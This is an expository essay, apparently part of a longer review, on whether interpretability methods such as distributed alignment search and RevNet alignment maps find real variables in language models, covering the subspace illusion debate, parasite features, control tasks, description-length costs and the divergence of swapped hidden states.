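Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as it should. If we swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead, the difference (4, 0, 4) projects to (2, 2, 0), and the new state is (3, 2, 1). The output is still 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third neuron did not change. The swap turned a difference in the first neuron into activity in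 the second, which is zero on every ordinary input.

Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in the MLP layers of transformers. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of width 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later computation. These dimensions can still carry information about the input, so they provide many disconnected directions.

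Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on indirect object identification. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which of the two positions holds the repeated name. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The earlier work found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the two groups. They nevertheless used DAS to find a single direction in that MLP, and another in the residual stream after the same layer.

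Each swap exchanged activations between two prompts that differ only in the order of the names, to try to make the model predict the wrong name. The table shows the percentage by which swaps reduce the model's preference for the right name (the difference between the two names' scores) and the share of swaps after which the model predicts the wrong name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

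| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model, but replacing one direction within it removes nearly half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues explain that the activation may contain two parts whose effects normally cancel, and that replacing the direction changes only one of them. Most of the effect disappears when they remove the disconnected part of the direction, even though that part does nothing by itself.

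"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" still treats the residual-stream direction found by DAS as a faithful account of how GPT-2 carries the position signal, and supports this with evidence that doesn't depend on DAS. Later heads choose a name through their attention scores, and the gradient of those scores gives a direction without a search for one whose swap changes the output. Swapping along the gradient direction removed 111.5 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the correct name, which means that the preference slightly reversed.

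### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Earlier layers can write information in any direction, and nothing makes those directions perpendicular to the ones that later layers ignore. A good representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part. They consider finding such a representation a discovery about the network's geometry.

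They support this with the toy network's third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the remainder in the swap formula moves the output from 1 to 1.8, while using the full direction moves it to 5. The remainder therefore keeps only 20 per cent of the effect, and the direction fails the test.

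That calculation leaves the remainder at its original length of about 0.45, whereas a DAS swap uses a unit vector. Rescaled to length one, the remainder is (0, 0.894, 0.447), the swapped state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so the swap keeps its whole effect. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that normalising the remainder, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, would make the apparent illusion larger. The illusory direction also passes the normalised test, because this network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Wu and colleagues' general point, that a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, doesn't depend on this calculation.

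Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. GPT-2 solves the task about 92 per cent of the time, and by the usual standard of IIA, a swap that flips only 4.2 per cent of predictions has failed to find the variable. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP, close to the original figures. A researcher who relied on IIA would not have reported the MLP direction. The other measure can also mislead, because it is a ratio. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half the model's preference for that name, even though that preference was tiny and the answer stays the same.

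Makelov and colleagues have reason to care about partial effects because several components often contribute to one signal. Three components that each remove half of the preference could together reverse the prediction.

In their second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer. A map trained on one pair would fit almost any model and probably wouldn't work on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

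The disagreement is partly about what an explanation should describe. The MLP direction is a real, though weak, finding about how the network responds to interventions, but a pathway that ordinary inputs never use doesn't explain how the network computes its answers on those inputs. The two sides also share an author, Geiger, who was the lead author of the original DAS paper and co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

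### Parasite features

Wu and colleagues' objections are harder to apply to the later work on what Sutter, Yao and colleagues call parasite features, because the swaps in that work succeed on held-out data. That work also starts from two directions.

Let f(x) be 0 or 1 depending on some property of the input, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. A unit vector $\psi_D$ is a discriminative direction if the hidden states of the two groups fall on opposite sides of a gap:

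$$\langle\psi_D, h\rangle > \delta_D \ \text{ if } f(x)=1, \qquad \langle\psi_D, h\rangle < -\delta_D \ \text{ if } f(x)=0 .$$

A unit vector $\psi_S$ is a steering direction if the output takes one form, such as a plural verb, whenever $\langle\psi_S, h\rangle > \delta_S$, and the other form whenever $\langle\psi_S, h\rangle < -\delta_S$. An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move states along a steering direction, and the two directions are causally unrelated in the network.

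Sutter, Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that gets verb number right and has one added neuron. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. Let the hidden state be (a, s), where a is the new neuron and s is an existing direction that controls the verb. The model continues with "are" if s is positive and "is" otherwise. Suppose s is −0.5 for every singular subject. Then "the man" has the state (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has (1, −0.5), and the model correctly continues both with "is".

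We now swap along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which is at 45 degrees to both axes. With "the man" as base and "the woman" as source, the difference is (2, 0), which projects to (1, 1). The new state is (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". With the roles reversed, the new state is (0, −1.5), and the model continues with "is". The verb never depends on gender, and the neuron that stores gender affects nothing, but these swaps suggest that the model has a gender variable that controls the number of the verb.

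This map is an ordinary rotation. If the source and base differ by D along the neuron's axis, swapping along a direction at angle θ to that axis moves s by D sin θ cos θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a rotation can move s by at most D/2, half the gap between the groups. If the neuron's values were ±0.3, the best swap would move s from −0.5 to −0.2, and the verb would stay singular.

A general invertible matrix doesn't have this limit, because it can read along one direction and write along another. Reading a and writing along (1, 2) turns the difference of 0.6 into a step of (0.6, 1.2). "The man" moves from (−0.3, −0.5) to (0.3, 0.7), and the verb becomes plural.

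### When a linear map can make the connection

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible matrix can connect any two such directions under a condition on how tightly the hidden states cluster. The argument is easiest to follow if the two directions are perpendicular. The matrix reads along $\psi_D$ and writes along $\psi_D + \lambda\psi_S$, so the swap is

$$h' = h_b + \langle\psi_D,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\,(\psi_D + \lambda\,\psi_S),$$

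and it moves the base along the steering direction by λ times the difference between source and base along $\psi_D$.

If the inputs belong to different groups, that difference is at least $2\delta_D$, and the step must be long enough to cross the steering threshold from any starting point. If they belong to the same group, the difference is at most the spread within a group, $\varepsilon_{spread}$, and the step must not cross a threshold. Both requirements hold if

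$$\frac{\varepsilon_{max} + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon_{gap}}{\varepsilon_{spread}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{max}$ is the largest distance of an ordinary state from zero along $\psi_S$ and $\varepsilon_{gap}$ is the shortest distance from an ordinary state to a steering threshold. A suitable λ exists when the groups are tight and far apart. Nothing in the condition refers to whether the network itself connects the two directions.

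The condition is stricter for rotations because there is no λ to adjust. The gap must satisfy $\delta_D > \varepsilon_{max} + \delta_S$, and there is also a limit on the spread within each group. The published proof swaps along the difference of the two directions, which moves states the wrong way under the definitions above. Swapping along their sum fixes the proof without changing the bounds.

The proof shows that a swap within a group does not change the base's output. This matches the algorithm only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs. That is true in the addition case below but not for the gender rule, because a normal model follows "the woman" with "is", while the rule requires "are".

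### Gender and verb number in three models

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested the gender rule on real models, using only sentences with singular subjects. They trained maps on 400 pairs and tested them on 50 others, intervening at the last token of the subject. For same-gender pairs, the target was no change in the model's preference, which avoids the mismatch with the rule.

They compared a one-dimensional rotation with the slightly more flexible map that adds an invertible 2 × 2 matrix. Because several continuations of each sentence are grammatical, they measured how much a swap raises the target verb form's probability relative to the other form, instead of using IIA. The measure is on a natural-log scale, where 2.5 means a factor of about 12.

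The flexible map did better than the rotation in Pythia-1b, but the results in two other models do not support a clean division between safe and unsafe linear maps:

| Model | Rotation, best layer | Rotation plus 2 × 2 matrix, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |

In GPT2-medium, the rotation did better than the flexible map in 20 of the 24 layers. The flexible map can reproduce any rotation by setting its matrix to the identity, so its lower scores must come from training. The rotation's own score is more troubling because a plain rotation made the "wrong" verb form about 12 times more likely, relative to the other, on the basis of gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues say the pattern could arise because rotations find parasites in this model or because parasites depend on scale, but they leave the question open.

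The fit is harmless in practice because a linguist would never propose this rule, but it shows that a linear map can indicate a mechanism that the model almost certainly lacks.

### The carry in two-digit addition

The carry in Llama-3.1-8B is a more serious case because researchers had proposed this variable in earnest. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with that of a source such as 18 + 11, which has none, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their maps on 34,400 pairs at the last token of the prompt and tested them on 1,000 others. The map with the 2 × 2 matrix, which succeeds where rotations fail, worked best in layer 20.

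That difference alone doesn't establish a parasite, because the model might store the carry in a way that only the more flexible map can isolate. They therefore tested whether the same method could also give the carry effects that no sensible algorithm requires. They retrained the map so that swapping the carry would change the answer by a chosen number n. For n = 3, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. The swaps succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every n from 1 to 10. Evidently, the map can connect the carry to an arbitrary shift in the answer, not just a shift of 10.

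They also placed hidden states at points across the plane that the 2 × 2 matrix acts on and recorded how the output changed. Along one diagonal, the prompts split into two clusters, one with a carry and one without. Along the other diagonal, the answer went up or down by 10. Both clusters lay in a central region where moving a state did not change the output. The verb-number map for gender showed the same pattern.

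For comparison, when the same kind of map was trained on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, each cluster of prompts lay inside the region that produces its own verb form. The angle between the diagonals depends on how the map stretches the plane, so I would put more weight on where the clusters lie. In the carry case, by contrast, ordinary states with and without a carry both lie in the neutral region, and their position in this plane does not make the model add 10.

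The last check removed the two-dimensional subspace from the hidden state. Llama's accuracy on additions fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12 per cent, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The model barely depends on the subspace, although the drop is a little larger than for random ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop is strong evidence but not proof.

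I find the evidence on the carry convincing, mainly because of the arbitrary shifts, but it doesn't rule out a carry variable in Llama. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that the model may represent one non-linearly, which would also explain why rotations found nothing.

In another case they report, Llama reads a sentence such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and names its sentiment. The map learned to steer the sentiment according to whether the subject was entertainment or food. When the two subjects came from different categories, it raised the odds of the target label by a factor of about 37 on average, even though the test nouns and adjectives did not occur in training.

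### What counts as causally unrelated

The definition of a parasite depends on the two directions being causally unrelated, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not have a general definition of that. They offer two conditions, which they consider sufficient in general but not necessary:

- Data-level independence means that the directions concern properties that are conceptually and causally separate in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number.
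- Subspace-level independence means that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the decision boundary that the steering direction sets.

Both conditions can fail even when the network processes the directions separately. A model may handle related properties through separate mechanisms. Two directions may also affect each other while another part of the model cancels the interaction.

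Data-level independence settles the gender example without any measurement, because English verbs don't agree with gender. The carry does affect the tens digit, so the argument there rests on the geometry, the arbitrary shifts and the ablation. The criterion is generally clearest when the feature is already implausible, and a plausible variable requires evidence about the particular network.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues regard the subspace illusion as a special case of their own finding. In the general case, later layers need not ignore the discriminative direction, which may store a real variable that the model uses for something else. The steering direction need not be dormant either. For example, the direction that controls verb number is active whenever a sentence has a plural subject. The swap can therefore produce the kind of state that the model reaches on other inputs, so a test for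 unusual states may have less to detect. The two directions can also represent different concepts and need not be perpendicular.

These differences answer Wu and colleagues' defence that a faithful representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore. The objection to a parasite is that the network does not use the one property to control the other. The carry is less clearly different from a dormant direction, because the prompts in that experiment all lie in the neutral region. The experiment does not show that any ordinary addition makes the model use the direction that shifts the answer by 10.

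### What linearity does rule out

A linear map still rules out many alignments that a RevNet allows. A one-dimensional linear swap can fit an algorithm only if a single weighted sum of the activations separates the variable's values and a single direction changes the output in the right way for every base. In hierarchical equality, for example, x1 and x2 match when their difference is zero, which is in the middle of the range of differences for objects that don't match. No threshold on a weighted sum of the inputs can separate the two cases, so a one-dimensional linear swap cannot find this truth value in a layer that only mixes the inputs, whereas a RevNet can compute it.

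This protection is weaker in large language models. If hidden states have 4,096 entries, a linear function can split up to 4,097 of them into any two groups, provided the states are in general position. A linear map trained on a few hundred prompts can therefore separate two arbitrary groups. Testing on held-out prompts reveals arbitrary labels, because the separation won't carry over, but it doesn't reveal a parasite, since gender and food are real regularities that the model's states also reflect on new sentences.

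Restricting the map from any invertible matrix to a rotation makes parasites harder to form but does not prevent them, as the 45-degree example and the result for GPT2-medium show. The restriction also makes the map miss variables that the network stores along overlapping directions. A successful linear swap is good evidence that the hidden state carries the source's value and that some direction in the state controls the output, but a high IIA does not show that the network itself connects the two.

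## Tests that separate found structure from fitted structure

A high IIA can come from the network, the map or both, and restricting the map to rotations does not show which. To show that the network contributes, an experimenter needs a result that the map would be unlikely to produce on its own. Researchers have looked for such results by testing maps on new inputs and in networks with random weights, and by examining the size of the map and the hidden states that swaps create.

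### Names absent from training

The RevNets that fitted the indirect object algorithm to untrained Pythia models passed a test on held-out sentences, but those sentences used names from the training data. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with one set of names for training and another for evaluation. They used the 410-million-parameter model, with swaps at layer 12, and trained the same maps on both the fully trained model and a copy with random weights.

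| Test prompts | Model | Orthogonal matrix | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, same names | random weights | poor fit | perfect fit |
| New sentences, same names | fully trained | close to perfect | close to perfect |
| New sentences, new names | random weights | no fit | no fit |
| New sentences, new names | fully trained | reasonably good fit | perfect fit |

With new names, the RevNet completely separates the trained model from the random one, although it is the same size for both. The trained model's later layers can probably already copy either name from the prompt, so the inverse map only has to change the signal that selects one, and the random layers have no such signal.

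This result is compatible with the generalisation that Sutter and colleagues report in the same paper. They describe the theorem's map as a form of overfitting, but note that their trained maps generalise to unseen test data, and they leave the reason to later work. The ordinary test data contain new sentences about known names, so a map can do well on them without memorising any swap, as long as it has learned something about each name.

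The test detects only maps that depend on the items it holds out. In hierarchical equality, every test object is new, but a RevNet still fitted a network with random weights because the RevNet had learned to compare any two objects. For HyperDAS, the obvious items to hold out are the cities, since it trained on all of them and its mask and one-to-one token pairing block other shortcuts.

Success on new items also doesn't show which algorithm a trained network uses. In the distributive law experiments, RevNets fitted both candidate algorithms to networks built to use one of them, and the fit held on new inputs. Parasite features can work on new nouns too. Failure on new items can also mislead, because a flexible map trained on too few names may not generalise even if the model has the variable.

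### Prediction as a standard for explanation

Causal abstraction researchers also rely on generalisation in their reply to the theorem. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem to an older philosophical debate. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that implementing a computation is trivial if it only requires some mapping from a system's states to the computation's states. The usual answer was that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is a stronger triviality argument because its maps meet the causal requirements too.

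They nevertheless keep the permissive definition of implementation. Anyone who has the constructed map can set each variable of the algorithm and get the predicted output. This is real control over the network, and they suggest reading the proof as a recipe for gaining that control. But they deny that every implementation in this sense explains much about the network.

One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, which it computes from all four objects at once. No variable stores whether the second pair matches, but it matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. A bijection can therefore map (D₁, D₂) to the two truth values of the both-equalities algorithm, and every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the circuit.

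However, the counterparts are complicated. To make the first pair count as matching, we have to fix D₁ at true and also replace the function that computes D₂ with one that checks only the second pair. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

Geiger and colleagues think people hesitate to say this circuit uses the both-equalities algorithm because they expect more from an explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do on untested inputs, after further training, or on a task with vague boundaries. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child solves the task by comparing two truth values, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If the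 child fails, the first test did not measure the general ability we assumed.

As evidence that this works for language models, they cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues. The study used linear maps to find variables, then used those variables to predict behaviour on variants of a task, such as the price task with amounts in Turkish lira. Roughly, models answered correctly when they matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

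This standard rules out untrained networks quickly, because the algorithm predicts correct answers on ordinary inputs and an untrained network doesn't produce them. It is harder to apply to a trained network. The algorithm that computes both equalities and the one that stores the first argument agree on every ordinary input, so they can differ only in the predictions they support about new kinds of object or further training. Swaps on the original data do not test those predictions. Geiger and colleagues do not specify how well a map must generalise, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

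The paper's reading of the RevNet experiments is too reassuring. Its claim that RevNets could not learn the interventions that the theorem guarantees is true of the algorithm that stores the first argument, but RevNets did learn the swaps for both equality algorithms and fitted the indirect object algorithm to untrained language models.

Another part of their account suggests a test that doesn't depend on new inputs. They hold that a state represents a property only if it can also misrepresent it. For example, if two different objects put the network into the state it normally has for identical objects, and the network then answers wrongly, the misrepresentation helps explain the error. So on inputs that the network gets wrong, a variable it uses should sometimes have the wrong value, whereas a map that computes the variable by itself would tend to give the right value even there. The test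 requires a network that makes enough mistakes, and some of those mistakes may arise in later layers and so give no evidence about the variable.

### Control tasks and random networks

Interpretability researchers faced a similar problem with probing classifiers, whose accuracy may come from the hidden states or from the probe. Interventions were meant to settle this by testing whether the network uses the information the probe finds. An expressive alignment map brings the ambiguity back because it can create the effect that the intervention is supposed to detect. Sutter and colleagues therefore review the remedies from the debate over probing.

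Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. They assigned each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe they used on the real task to predict it. The labels have no meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Selectivity indicates how far to trust the real result.

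For an alignment map, the counterpart is an algorithm the network could not plausibly use. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied control tasks to interventions in *CausalGym*, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues later ran a similar check by training maps that made the carry change a sum by an arbitrary amount.

A control is informative only if it is about as hard to fit as the real algorithm. In hierarchical equality, none of the trained maps fitted the algorithm that stores the first argument, although the hidden states seem to encode that argument. A RevNet, however, fitted the algorithm that stores both equalities fairly well, even to a random network. An experimenter who used the first-argument algorithm as the control would have wrongly judged the RevNet to be selective.

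Another control keeps the algorithm and the map but uses a network with random weights, which removes anything learned in training. Sutter and colleagues tested the both-equalities algorithm in layer 1, with eight latent variables for each truth value and their most powerful RevNet. IIA was near 1 on the trained network and above 0.80 on the random one, where chance is 0.50. The map therefore gained more than 0.30 over chance without any learned structure in the network, and training added less than 0.20.

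That difference doesn't measure how much of the algorithm the trained network contains, because IIA cannot rise above 1. With an eight-layer RevNet on Pythia and the same names in training and test, the trained and random models both score close to 1, so the difference is practically zero. Yet the test with new names shows that the trained model contributes something. For the two smallest Pythia models, the difference is negative because the RevNets fitted the random weights better than the trained ones.

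The comparison can also make a false fit look genuine. A parasite feature connects two directions in the hidden states, and training may have created both directions even though the map supplies the connection. A random network might lack one of them, so its IIA would be low, and the high IIA on the trained network would seem to reflect a learned variable.

### What a larger map should cost

Another remedy from the probing debate is to report a probe's complexity with its accuracy. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues did this by comparing the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. For alignment maps, we could plot IIA against map size and prefer the algorithm that needs the smaller map. The Pythia results show the expected pattern, because maps with one or two coupling layers reach a perfect fit only later in training, when the model has learned more.

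To choose between two algorithms, however, we have to decide how much an extra coupling layer must raise IIA to be worth adding. In the distributive law task, this threshold can change which algorithm we choose, because an orthogonal matrix fits And-Or better than And-Or-And, while small RevNets fit And-Or-And better. It is also unclear how to measure a map's size, since a RevNet can fit early Pythia checkpoints that an orthogonal matrix with about as many parameters cannot.

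Voita and Titov proposed description length as a common unit in 2020. The idea is to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In the simplest version, the sender transmits the probe and then corrects its mistakes. If a map has an IIA of a on balanced true and false answers, the corrections cost about

$$-a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits per swap. This is one bit at an IIA of 0.50, where the map is no help.

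We can apply this to round figures close to the hierarchical equality results. Suppose a RevNet with 5,120 weights of 32 bits each reaches an IIA of 0.99 on a trained network and 0.80 on a random one. The map costs about 164,000 bits in both cases. These are the total numbers of bits for two sizes of dataset:

| Number of swaps | Without a map | RevNet on trained network | RevNet on random network |
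|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 1,280,000 | 267,000 | 1,088,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 172,000 | 236,000 |

The RevNet saves bits on neither network with the smaller dataset, but on both with the larger one, including the random network, which has learned nothing. The networks and IIAs are the same in both rows, so the result depends on how many swaps the experimenter collects. It would also change if we stored each weight with 16 bits instead of 32. The trained network always has the shorter code, but using this as the test again relies on comparison with a random network.

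Voita and Titov also described an online code, which does not encode the probe's weights. It trains the probe on a small block of data, uses it to transmit the next block, retrains on all the data so far, and repeats. Properties that the probe learns from few examples get short codes. For RevNets, the code length would partly depend on the training method. On the untrained 31-million-parameter Pythia, for example, a better optimiser might have made the sudden late drop in the loss come earlier, which would have shortened the code without any change to the model.

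Sutter and colleagues conclude that the probing literature never resolved the trade-off. One reason is that the amount of information in a hidden state is the wrong quantity to measure. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of that amount. But a state that identifies the whole sentence contains all the grammatical information in the sentence, whichever layer the state comes from. The theorem about alignment maps relies on the same fact. Interpretability researchers need to know whether later layers use a variable, and neither the size of a RevNet nor the size of a matrix measures that.

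They advise deciding case by case. If there is reason to think the network encodes a feature linearly, they suggest restricting the map to linear functions. Otherwise, the experimenter has to study the trade-off without a rule for resolving it.

### Measuring how far swapped states stray

A swap that only exchanges one value for another should produce a hidden state that the network could also reach on some ordinary input. Grant and colleagues tested whether common interventions do this. Their main measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into another:

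$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\gamma}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - \hat h_j\rVert .$$

The $h_i$ are N natural states, the $\hat h_j$ are N states after an intervention, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of $h_i$ that moves to $\hat h_j$. The shares for each state add up to 1. The baseline is the distance between two sets of natural states.

Grant and colleagues applied the measure to three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and Boundless DAS on Alpaca. All three had a distance above the baseline, although Boundless DAS uses only a rotation and has a high IIA on this task. Some divergence is hard to avoid. They prove that if natural states fill a convex region, exchanging coordinates between them always produces states inside that region only if the region is a box with sides parallel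 to the coordinate axes.

#### Harmless and harmful divergence

Divergence does not necessarily invalidate an experiment. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, any displacement v with Wv = 0 has no effect on that product. More generally, Grant and colleagues treat a displacement as harmless if adding it to any natural state leaves the output of the computation under study unchanged. They stress that whether a displacement is harmless depends on the claim being made. A displacement that doesn't affect the final output may still change an intermediate layer, which would matter for a claim about that layer.

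Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs and influences the output only after the intervention. Their example is a layer with four neurons that feeds three ReLU units. The network assigns the input to class A if the sum of the three units is positive, and to class B otherwise. The units compute

$$0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5, \qquad h_2 - 0.5, \qquad h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4,$$

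with negative results set to zero. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero for all four.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first state of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units are now zero and the third is 0.5, so the network outputs A. An experimenter would conclude that this direction represents the class, but the output comes from the third unit, which the network never uses on natural inputs.

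The effect of such a change may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours C. When the signal is 0, the altered state still gives A, as the hypothesis predicts. When the signal is 1, every natural state keeps its usual class, but the altered state gives C. Experiments that never vary the context would miss this, and no one can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting divergence and testing interventions in several contexts.

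#### Training the map to stay close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second loss to DAS. For each swap, the algorithm specifies the values that its variables should have afterwards. The method collects natural states with exactly these values and averages them to obtain a target, $h_{CL}$, which they call a counterfactual latent vector. The loss rewards swapped states for being near this target and pointing in the same direction:

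$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h,\, h_{CL}).$$

On Alpaca, giving this loss a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance and left IIA about the same. A more detailed test used artificial hidden states for ten classes and a small network trained to classify them. The test replaced the usual DAS loss with a version of the new loss that acts only on the swapped subspaces. The distance along the relevant dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both maps had an IIA above 0.99.

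They also trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. The new loss gave a higher IIA on the second group. Across these runs, the distance measured in training accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in IIA on the new classes, so divergence may help predict which maps will generalise, though the evidence comes from simple artificial data.

The four-neuron network also shows a weakness in the targets. The average of its two natural states for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which makes all three units zero, so the network assigns this state to class B. An average of natural states may not be natural, especially if the states lie on a curve.

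#### What a flexible inverse can still do

These results matter for non-linear maps because a flexible inverse can send a mixed vector to almost any state that gives the right output. The theorem's construction uses this freedom to pick states that no input produces. Measuring how far the resulting states diverge from those that inputs produce could therefore expose some false fits.

It would not expose all of them, because the construction can also choose unused states that lie very close to natural ones. Take the earlier network with two inputs, whose states are (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and which outputs 1 if the first entry is positive. One candidate algorithm outputs the stored copy v, and another outputs the input x and ignores v. We can fit both with nearby states:

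| Swap | Algorithm outputs v | Algorithm outputs x |
|---|---|---|
| Base 0, source 1 | (1.01, 0) | (−1.01, 0) |
| Base 1, source 0 | (−1.01, 0) | (1.01, 0) |

Both maps have an IIA of 1. Over the four possible pairs of base and source, the earth mover's distance between the swapped and natural states is 0.005 for each map, compared with a distance of 2 between the two natural states. Yet the algorithms predict opposite outputs whenever the base and source inputs differ. So while a large distance is a reason for suspicion, a small distance is weak evidence that the map found something in the network.

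The additional loss would not help here because there are no natural states to average. After a swap between different inputs, v and x have different values, which never happens on a natural input. In tasks where the required combinations do occur naturally, the targets exist, but a sufficiently flexible inverse could learn to produce them too. Grant and colleagues consider only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues report IIA for their RevNets but do not measure divergence. It is therefore an open question whether trained RevNets, particularly those that fit random networks, rely on states far from natural ones or have learned to imitate natural states.
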